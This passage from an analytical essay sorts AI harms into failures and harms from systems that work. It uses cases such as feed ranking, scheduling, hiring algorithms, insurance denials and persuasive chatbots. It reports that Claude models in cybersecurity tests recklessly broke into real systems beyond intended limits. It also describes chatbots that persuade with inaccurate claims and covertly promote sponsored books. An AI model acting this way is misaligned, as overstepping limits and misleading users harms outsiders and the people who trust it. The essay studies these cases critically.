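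The political tweets in the engagement feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. Reading them made users feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

Whether this counts as effectiveness harm depends on what Twitter claimed for the algorithm. If Twitter claimed that the algorithm increases engagement, it worked, since Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with it than with a chronological feed. An algorithm that predicted engagement better would probably show people even more of what provokes them. If Twitter claimed that the algorithm shows people what they want to see, some of the harm is failure harm, because that claim was barely true for tweets in general and false for political ones.

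Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on what people said they wanted. They selected the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that the user had rated. This feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

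A feed that perfectly satisfied its readers could still spread hostility towards people who had no say in it. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile, and users did not see more tweets from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

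Defenders of engagement ranking usually argue that it shows people more relevant posts. Someone who follows hundreds of accounts can't read everything, and a chronological feed favours whoever posted last. The study gives this defence some support, because users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall and felt a little happier, but also angrier, after reading them. Twitter users could also switch to the chronological feed.

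The lasting harm is also uncertain. Milli and colleagues measured reactions immediately after each tweet. They cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months. Neither study could measure whether writers post angrier content once they learn that anger gets attention. If they do, the chronological feed will also become angrier, and comparing the two feeds will understate the algorithm's effect.

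### Starbucks' schedules

Shops and restaurants use scheduling software to match staffing to the number of customers they expect. Suppose a café needs five baristas on each of its three busy days a week and three on each of the other four. If it switches from scheduling five every day to following demand, it pays for 27 shifts a week instead of 35, which cuts its wage bill by 23%. The café no longer pays for idle hours on quiet days, but the baristas lose eight shifts' pay a week between them. If the café learns only at the last minute which days will be busy, the baristas also cannot know in advance when they will work.

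In August 2014 Jodi Kantor reported in The New York Times on Jannette Navarro, a Starbucks barista and single mother in San Diego. Starbucks planned its staffing with software from Kronos. Navarro rarely knew her hours more than three days before the working week began, so she kept having to rearrange her son's care. Some baristas had to close a shop late at night and open it again a few hours later, which staff called "clopening". Within days Starbucks promised its 130,000 baristas at least a week's notice of their hours and an end to these back-to-back shifts. Scheduling software can easily follow both rules, but the rules make it harder to cut every idle hour.

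Better software could reduce this harm or increase it. Accurate predictions of customer numbers two weeks ahead would let managers publish schedules earlier, so baristas could plan their lives even though their hours still varied. More accurate hourly updates would let managers call people in or send them home at even shorter notice. A company trying to minimise labour costs will want both abilities, and has no reason to publish schedules earlier unless it also gains from doing so. Most of the harm would remain even with perfect forecasts, as long as demand varies and workers bear the burden of that variation.

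Lower labour costs can keep prices down and struggling shops open. Some workers, such as students, want hours that vary, and scheduling software may distribute unpopular shifts more evenly than a manager with favourites. These are reasonable arguments for flexible scheduling, but they apply much less to short notice of shifts, which suits hardly anyone.

It is also unclear how well such systems serve their owners. In an experiment published in 2018, Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues gave some Gap clothing stores more stable schedules, and sales in those stores rose by about 7%. A scheduling program counts wages directly, but it may not count sales lost because tired or inexperienced staff served customers badly. It can therefore cut labour costs as its seller promised and still reduce the owner's profit. If that happened at Starbucks, a program that measured profit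 more accurately would have given baristas better schedules.

### When every employer buys the more accurate algorithm

Pricing and scheduling software can hurt people even when only a few companies use it, while hiring software can cause a different problem when many employers use the same product. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that each employer can gain by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm, whatever the others do, but they can all end up with worse employees than if none had switched. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver has a reason to use it.

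In the model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that both firms can buy. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. The two recruiters make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same list with the same mistakes.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. One standard way to model mistakes, the Mallows model, makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Say that each wrongly ordered pair makes a recruiter's ranking 2 times less likely and the algorithm's ranking 2.2 times less likely. A recruiter then gets the whole order right 38% of the time, and the algorithm 41%. The average value of the person each firm hires is:

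| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only firm A uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.14 |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.19 | 6.19 |

If B uses its recruiter, A gains by switching to the algorithm, because 6.41 is more than 6.21. If B uses the algorithm, A still gains by switching, because 6.19 is more than 6.14. The same is true for B, so both switch and end up with 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 they started with.

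The loss falls on the firm that chooses second. The first firm's hire is worth 7.39 on average with the algorithm and 7.14 with a recruiter, so the first firm gains 0.25 from the algorithm. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second name on the same list, and its hire is worth 5.00 on average. When both use recruiters, the second firm's recruiter forms a separate opinion and may spot an excellent candidate whom the first firm wrongly passed over. The second firm's hire is then worth 5.27 on average, so it loses 0.27 when both firms use the algorithm instead, slightly more than the first firm gains.

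If the seller promised only that the algorithm would beat a recruiter, it works as advertised, so this loss is not a harm from failure. But a much better algorithm would remove the loss. If each wrongly ordered pair made the algorithm's ranking 2.5 times less likely instead of 2.2, both firms would get 6.35 when both used it, more than they got from their recruiters. The loss occurs because the algorithm's improvement on a recruiter is too small to make up for the lost second opinion. In the pricing simulations, by contrast, customers paid more because the programs had learned to make more profit.

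Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under the Mallows model this can happen for any set of candidates and any recruiter accuracy, if the algorithm's accuracy falls within a certain range. It does not happen under every model of error. Under one they examined, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same algorithm as its rival than by using an equally accurate recruiter. The losses can also be small. In one example with three firms, each firm's result fell from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another with two firms, the total fell by about 4%.

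Those small figures support the case for shared algorithms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". Employers can also argue that a shared algorithm is cheap and applies the same standard to every applicant.

These measures of welfare include only employers' gains, and applicants may see consistency differently. In the example with three candidates, the best one is left without a job 11.6% of the time when both firms use recruiters and 12.4% of the time when both use the algorithm, even though the algorithm is more accurate. The difference is small with two firms, but it matters more as the number of firms grows. An applicant whom one recruiter underrates may get a fairer reading at another firm. A more accurate shared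 algorithm would underrate fewer people, but it would repeat each mistake at every firm that uses it, leaving those applicants with fewer places to apply.

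## Hard cases: for whom does the system work?

The shared hiring algorithm outperforms a recruiter, as its seller promised, yet it can leave both employers and applicants worse off. A sceptic could generalise from such cases and object that "works" always means "works for some purpose". Since people have different purposes, any harm could count as failure or success depending on whose purpose one picks, and calling it a failure harm or an effectiveness harm would show only whose purpose the speaker favours.

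Mökander and Schroeder are open to this objection because they themselves switch the purpose by which they judge a system. They judge failure by the deployers' claims, but they judge working "too well" by how efficiently a system serves somebody's ends. A single system can therefore fail as advertised and work too well. For example, a program that rejects honest claimants may reduce spending on benefits even though it fails to identify who qualifies for them.

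### Three standards

People who say that a system works usually judge it by one of three standards. The first is the maker's claims, which are what the developer or seller says the system does. The second is the deployer's goal, which is what the organisation using the system wants to achieve, whether or not it admits this in public. The third is the interests of affected people, which are what they need to live well, such as an income, medical care or an honest answer.

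The maker's claims, the deployer's goals and the interests of affected people are each inadequate alone as a standard for whether a system works. A maker can choose claims that are easy to meet. A deployer's goal may be secret or vary between managers. If the standard is the interests of affected people, every harm is a failure by definition, so a perfectly reliable AirTag counts as broken when a stalker uses it.

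The test for failure harm and effectiveness harm combines two of the standards. A system works if it does what its maker claims, and it causes harm if it damages the interests of the people it affects. The deployer's goal is not part of the test, but it helps explain why some failures last for years, because it determines whether the people in charge of a system have a reason to fix it.

### Errors that pay the deployer

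In 2006 Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to automate how the state decided who qualified for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid. The ten-year contract was worth more than $1 billion. Call centres and scanned documents replaced caseworkers who had each looked after particular families. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, reports in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the state denied more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54% more than in the three years before. A common reason was "failure to cooperate", which could mean that an applicant had missed a phone call or that the contractors had lost a form.

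The 54% is a rise in the number of denials, not in the share of applications denied. A recession began in December 2007 and probably brought in more applicants, so automation may not explain the whole increase. But the state saved a benefit payment each time it wrongly denied someone, and it spent nothing more on applicants who gave up.

After an outcry, Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009 and sued IBM, and the courts eventually held that IBM had breached it. A government that cared only about spending less would have had little reason to cancel or sue, so these actions are evidence that Indiana did not want the errors.

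Private health insurers have a stronger incentive. Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays insurers a fixed amount for each older or disabled person they cover, so an insurer keeps whatever it does not spend on care. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, a tool its subsidiary naviHealth had built. The tool compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones and projects how many days of care the person should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year more, until he died.

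The complaint alleges that about 90% of patients who appealed won, but that only about 0.2% appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the insurer would keep what it saved on the other 9,982. The average gain from a denial is:

gain = cost of care − chance of appeal × (chance that the appeal succeeds × cost of care + cost of handling the appeal)

Suppose the care costs $10,000 and handling an appeal costs the insurer $1,000. At the complaint's rates, the insurer gains an average of $9,980 per denial. With these invented costs, denying care would stop being profitable only if every patient appealed. The formula leaves out fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and it does not show that anyone at UnitedHealth made this calculation.

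The 90% covers only denials that patients appealed, so posts on social media are wrong to call it the algorithm's error rate. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the unchallenged denials were probably right more often. Reversals are also common across the industry. Potter reports that private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. About 2.8 million denials were therefore never appealed. These figures include denials in which no algorithm played a part.

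Internal documents give better evidence about how naviHealth used the tool. According to Potter, they show a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If managers applied the target to each patient, a projected stay of 19 days could vary by only about four and a half hours. The target also makes the tool's accuracy very hard to check, because when staff send patients home on the projected day to meet it, the records match the projection even if it was wrong.

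UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. A spokesperson for its Optum division told the trade publication Becker's that staff use it as a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). If the company claims only that the tool is a guide, much less of the harm can count as the tool's failure. The families reply that staff do not treat the tool as a guide, because they face discipline for departing from it.

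Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 the court dismissed several of the families' claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The case therefore depends on what UnitedHealth promised its members, and only partly on the accuracy of nH Predict. In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families argue that they paid premiums for a promised review of their claims, and would not have paid as much if they had known the company would use nH Predict instead. On this argument, UnitedHealth would have broken its promise even if the tool were perfectly accurate.

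The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members. Under the order, the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Potter lists two related suits that were still open in September 2026. One is a class action on nearly identical facts against Humana, which also used nH Predict. The other is against Cigna over a system called PxDx, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

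If nH Predict wrongly projected that patients were ready to go home, the result is failure harm, since accurate projections would have prevented it. But an insurer has much less reason to replace a tool whose errors save it money than one whose errors cost it money.

### Automation that is barely worth buying

A mediocre system can also hurt people without making any errors. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe "so-so technologies", which are just good enough for companies to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers they replace. One of their examples is automated customer service.

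Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation has two opposing effects on the demand for workers. The displacement effect reduces demand because machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect increases it because cheaper production lowers prices, so customers buy more and companies need more people for the remaining tasks. Customers may also spend what they save on other things, which creates work elsewhere. A so-so technology displaces as many workers as an excellent one but produces almost none of the savings that would create new demand.

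Suppose that translating a document takes a translator ten hours at £30 an hour, and that customers order 1,000 documents a year. Software then replaces four of the ten hours. The so-so version costs £28.50 per hour replaced, and the excellent version costs £3. Prices fall in line with costs, and each 1% cut in price brings in about 1.5% more orders.

| | No software | So-so software | Excellent software |
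|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per document | £300 | £294 | £192 |
| Documents ordered | 1,000 | 1,031 | 1,953 |
| Translators' hours per document | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Translators' hours in total | 10,000 | 6,185 | 11,719 |

In both cases, the displacement effect is a 40% cut in the hours each document needs. Orders rise by only 3% with the so-so software, so translators lose 38% of their work, whereas orders nearly double with the excellent software and translators end up with 17% more work. These results depend on how customers respond to prices. If each 1% price cut brought in only about 1% more orders, even the excellent software would reduce translators' hours by 6%.

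With the so-so software, customers together save about £6,200 a year, and translators lose about £114,000 in wages, though some will find other work. The software company receives about £117,500.

If the so-so software does what its seller promised, the translators' loss is effectiveness harm, because a product can work as claimed without working well. As with the shared hiring algorithm, a much better product would have removed the harm.

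Something like this may be happening to American office workers, but the evidence is mixed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that companies had mostly stopped hiring people, rather than laid them off. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it had barely changed across the whole economy.

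The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. The timing supports their caution, since the decline in these sectors started long before advances in AI threatened widespread job losses, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The entry-level figures are somewhat better evidence because they separate industries by how much AI they use, but some of the same industries may have over-hired in the pandemic.

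The figures also don't show whether the automation is so-so. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) summarises the trend as higher productivity with fewer office jobs, which fits both good and so-so technology. In the translation example, output per hour of translators' work rises by 67% with either product, because translators now do in six hours what took ten. To tell the two apart, an economist would need to know the full cost of production, including the software.

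### Chatbots that persuade with wrong facts

A chatbot can work very well for the campaign that deploys it while misinforming the people it talks to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, moral appeals, or giving facts and evidence. They measured persuasion by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group. They also had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

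Facts and evidence worked best. Models with this instruction shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. But when the most persuasive models concentrated on facts, fewer of their facts were right:

| Share of claims rated accurate | Other strategies | Facts and evidence |
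|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Training for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points. These chatbots made 22.1 factual claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. A user would therefore read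 six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the number of claims a model made. Perhaps a model that has to make 25 factual claims in a short conversation runs out of accurate ones. Persuasiveness and accuracy can also improve together. Among models the researchers had trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

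If the errors are a by-product, a better chatbot could avoid them and persuade people just as well. Misinformation from a chatbot that its maker describes as accurate is therefore failure harm. But the campaign could still pay for a chatbot to shift opinions, and if that is a harm, it is effectiveness harm. A campaign that only wants votes has little reason to pay for accuracy, much as an insurer has little reason to correct errors that save it money.

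People might still be safe if it were much harder to persuade them of false claims than true ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers limited reassurance. AI persuaders succeeded 83% of the time and humans 65%. The humans did clearly better when they argued for the truth. The models' advantage from arguing for the truth was smaller and just short of statistical significance, so it may well be real but is less certain.

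It is unclear how much of this carries over to real campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot. In their first experiment, though, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Shopping is a more likely setting, because people already ask chatbots what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than chance. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did. A warning and a "Sponsored" label only reduced this to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the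 researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only 14.6% of them reported noticing any bias.

The chatbot worked for the sponsor but failed anyone who took it for an impartial adviser. But the experiment does not show that the readers were worse off. They were as willing as the search users to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, and learning about the sponsorship reduced the share who kept it by only about five percentage points. Since Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored titles at random, those books were no worse on average than the others. A real shop would be more likely to promote whatever earned it the most, and its customers could lose more.

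### The written goal and the intended goal

The reward model in the persuasion experiments scored replies only on how far they would change someone's mind. For a campaign that wanted honest persuasion, this would be what engineers call a misspecified objective, because the software would succeed at changing minds at the expense of honesty. The imagined tax system would have the same problem if its designers asked only for a low Gini index and it made everyone equally poor.

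In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The written task required the models to break into a system, but the testers had wanted to measure that skill without hurting anyone.

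Whether this was failure harm depends on what the developer claims about the model. If it claims only that the model can complete hacking tasks, the model worked as claimed, and a more skilful one could have broken into more systems. If it claims that the model stays within the limits its users intend, the model failed. A developer that sells a model to businesses almost has to make some version of the second claim, since no business would knowingly buy an assistant that ignored the limits of its job. On that view, the break-ins are mostly failure harm, although the testers' mistake was also a cause.

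In 2022 Raji and colleagues dismissed fears of misspecified objectives as premature, because those fears assume that the industry can get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective. They argued that a system has to work before it can work too well. The models in Anthropic's tests were capable enough to cause real damage while pursuing a stated task, so for some tasks the fear is no longer premature. Misspecified objectives are also a concern in less capable systems. Optum's ImpactPro made fairly ordinary predictions of patients' costs, but hospitals needed to know how ill the patients were.

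### A system that works for a criminal

In misuse, the system helps a user who wants to do harm, even though nobody has given it the wrong objective. The fear of misuse has gained support since Raji and colleagues described it as resting partly on hype. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against tournament winners, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research, the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Its advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching.

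This ability would be useful to both a swindler and a charity. In the same study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate their own money to Save the Children. Whether the result is good or bad depends on the user's goal, and a more persuasive system would serve either user better. Misuse therefore looks like a clear example of effectiveness harm.

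Misuse becomes a borderline case when the maker promises to prevent it. Many AI companies claim that their models refuse to help with crimes. If one of those models writes a swindler's messages, the result is failure harm, because the harm would not have occurred had the model worked as claimed. If the company made no such promise, the same messages cause effectiveness harm. In the 2025 experiments, the reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the safeguards that a large company builds into its own service.

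A company can turn a failure harm into an effectiveness harm by promising less, but this classification doesn't settle how much blame the company deserves. A company that promised nothing and could easily have prevented a fraud may deserve more blame than one that seriously tried to prevent one and failed.

Some promises about misuse may also be impossible to keep in full. A company testing its own network and a thief trying to break into it may send a model exactly the same request. A model that cannot distinguish between them will either help some thieves or refuse some honest engineers. The test supposes that the model performs as claimed, but no model could fully keep such a promise in this case.

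### Sorting causes instead of systems

The same system often succeeds by one standard and fails by another:

| System | The maker's claims | The deployer's goal | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana's benefits system | Failed, by denying eligible people | Cut spending, but the state cancelled it | Lost benefits |
| nH Predict, if the families are right | Failed, by projecting too few days | Worked, by reducing the cost of care | Went without care or paid for it |
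| So-so translation software | Works | Works, but saves little | Translators lose work, customers save slightly |
| Chatbot trained to persuade | Fails if the maker promised accuracy | Works | Some come to believe false claims |
| Chatbot that promotes sponsored books | Fails if sold as an impartial adviser | Works | Many follow advice without knowing who paid for it |
| Models in Anthropic's tests | Failed if the maker promised to respect limits | Failed, since the testers wanted no damage | Outsiders suffered break-ins |
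| Model that helps a swindler | Fails if the maker promised refusals | Works for the swindler | Victims lose money |

The sceptic is therefore right that nobody can say whether an AI system works without naming a standard, but that doesn't make the answer a matter of taste. Once people agree on a claim, whether a particular harm would disappear if the claim were true is a question of fact, though often a hard one. UnitedHealth and the families, for example, could agree that accurate projections would have spared patients who needed longer care, and still disagree about whether the company wanted accuracy.

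The distinction applies to causes of harm, and one system can cause harm in several ways, as SyRI did. A single harm can also depend on both a system's errors and its strengths. Someone who bases their vote on a chatbot's false claim does so because the chatbot was both wrong and convincing. By the test, this is failure harm if the maker promised accuracy, but a less convincing chatbot would also have prevented it.

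Mökander and Schroeder's first claim holds as a claim about distinct challenges rather than distinct systems, which is how they wrote it. Indiana's benefits system presented both challenges. If the state had stopped losing forms and missing calls, every remaining denial would have followed the rules, but families who had relied on a caseworker they knew would still have had to deal with a call centre.

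## How recorded harms divide, and what more capable AI changes

Nobody knows how much of the harm from AI comes from failure and how much from effectiveness. The best available count is by Mia Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 harms and near misses. AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200, far more than any other cause. Given the sample size, the share for the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%.

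### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann had earlier studied more than 200 incidents, tracing the chain of events that led from an AI system's deployment to the harm. She found six recurring patterns, which she calls mechanisms, and used the random sample to check that they still fitted newer incidents. Her study does not use the test for failure and effectiveness harm, but most of the mechanisms fall mainly on one side of it:

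| Mechanism | What happens | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Effectiveness |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system against its developer's wishes | Effectiveness, or failure if the developer promised to prevent it |
| Attack | A hacker makes a system leak data, misbehave or stop | Failure, if the developer claimed it was secure |
| AI failure | A system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | Failure |
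| Failure of human oversight | A supervisor misses or accepts a system's mistake | Usually failure |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects in a particular setting | Usually effectiveness |

Hoffmann's main division is between intentional harm (design, misuse and attack) and unintentional harm. Effectiveness harm can be either. An app that makes fake nude pictures of real women harms them by design, and a more realistic app would harm them more. Integration harm is unintentional harm from a working system in a setting that does not suit it. Hoffmann's examples include Starbucks' scheduling software and Amazon's search engine, which ranked products containing vaccine misinformation above accurate ones while promoting popular and relevant goods as it normally does.

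Some integration harm may be the result of failure. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, and it led to about 70 dispatches a day. After that, officers took longer to reach emergency callers and were less likely to make an arrest. If many alerts were false alarms, a more accurate detector would have given officers some of that time back, but if the alerts were for real shots that nobody had reported, a better detector would have led to even more dispatches.

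Failures of oversight can be just as hard to classify. NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Many states require doctors to consult it before prescribing, and police in some states can see its data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and that patients in real pain struggle to get medicine. More accurate scores would help some of these patients, but frightened doctors might still undertreat anyone with a high score.

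In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or used one built for harm, because outsiders can rarely see which model a system contains. This affects the split between the two kinds of harm, because misuse counts as failure harm if the maker promised to prevent it. If all 48 involved a broken promise, and none is already among the 89 counted as failure harm, failure harm would account for 137 incidents, or 69% of the sample. If none did, the share could be as low as 45%.

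### What the databases miss

The database depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories and subjects people are already arguing about. Hoffmann suspects that it therefore underrepresents integration harms relative to misuse. It also records events, so it leaves out harms that don't occur as distinct events. She mentions AI's energy consumption, students' overreliance on AI, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

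Suppose pricing software raises the rent of 100,000 households by $20 a month. Together they lose $24 million a year, but each household's loss is too small to make much of a news story, and the database may have no entry on the increases until somebody sues. A wrongful arrest, by contrast, can produce an entry within days. An entry can also cover either a single injury or a news story about many, so even a complete list of incidents would not show how many people were harmed.

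Failures go unrecorded too. Most patients never appeal when private Medicare plans refuse to cover their care, and companies rarely have to publish the faults they find in testing. But a failure produces a wrong result that someone may discover later, whereas people harmed by a working system may have no mistake to point to. Hoffmann's 89 incidents are therefore good evidence that failures are common, but weak evidence that failures do more harm than systems that work.

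### A different pattern in generative AI

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They took them from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. Two researchers coded what had gone wrong in each incident, often choosing more than one cause. These were the most common:

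| Cause | Incidents | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | Effectiveness, unless the maker promised to prevent it |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 | Mostly effectiveness |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | Mostly effectiveness |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 56 | Failure |
| Output that breaks the norms of its context | 36 | Failure |

Li and colleagues call all of these "failure modes", using the phrase broadly for anything that goes wrong between a system, its makers, its users and society. An artist whose work was used for training without their being asked has a complaint even if the resulting model is excellent. A magazine that receives thousands of machine-written stories will not be better off when they become harder to distinguish from human writing.

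Problems with how people used the AI contributed to 301 incidents (60%), and problems with how companies had developed or tested it contributed to 118 (24%). In Hoffmann's sample, which covers all types of AI, failure was the leading cause. The type of technology probably explains part of the difference. A swindler can use a voice generator to impersonate a company's chief executive but has little use for a benefits formula. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all types of AI also found that most of the harm was not malicious.

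Journalism may also explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues think newspapers overreport deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand, and deepfakes caused much of the malicious harm in their data. Incident databases can therefore exaggerate one type of effectiveness harm while missing the slower types almost completely.

Most of the harm fell on people who were not using the AI. Li and colleagues argue that this removes an ordinary check on risky behaviour, since people who choose a technology for its benefits usually bear some of its dangers too. For example, someone who makes a deepfake gets the image he wanted, while the harm falls on the woman in it. Hallucination, by contrast, was the most common cause of harm to the AI's users, who have a reason to complain to the company or stop paying.

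The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, covers some of what the databases leave out. It classifies risks instead of counting incidents, and divides those from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and a possible loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

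The systemic risks in the report are effects on jobs and human autonomy, and most of them would be effectiveness harms. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken people's critical thinking, and a more accurate tool would give them less reason to practise it. One exception is automation bias, the report's term for people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. A student who copies an unchecked answer, for example, gets a worse mark only if the answer is wrong.

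### Criti-hype and the functionality assumption

With the records so incomplete, critics of AI disagree about which kind of harm deserves more attention. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Raji and colleagues summarise his example of disinformation researchers who accepted companies' boasts that recommendation algorithms could control what people buy and how they vote. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy, claimed to target voters by personality, but its personality scores turned out to be "barely better than chance".

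Raji and colleagues also criticize their own field for the functionality assumption, the unspoken belief that deployed AI systems work. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines in which few documents mentioned that AI might not work as advertised. They find the same belief in research on balancing accuracy against fairness, because it assumes the model was accurate before anyone adjusted it. They call fears of AI that works too well "wishful worries".

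Mökander and Schroeder make the opposite complaint about the same research. They write that scholars of fairness, accountability and transparency focus on systems that fail to work as intended, and neglect the tensions that remain, and may grow, when systems do work as intended.

The two descriptions can be reconciled, because both complaints about neglect can be fair. If an audit checks hiring software only for bias, Mökander and Schroeder would count it as attention to failure, while Raji and colleagues object that it takes the software's usefulness for granted. Such an audit also doesn't address whether a company should rank people by score at all.

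Vinsel's charge applies to critics who treat a seller's claims as established. They give the seller free advertising and may draw attention away from people like Brian Russell, the Michigan father bankrupted by a false accusation of fraud. The charge does not apply to critics who assume the claims are true only for the sake of argument, as the test for effectiveness harm requires.

### What has dated and what has not

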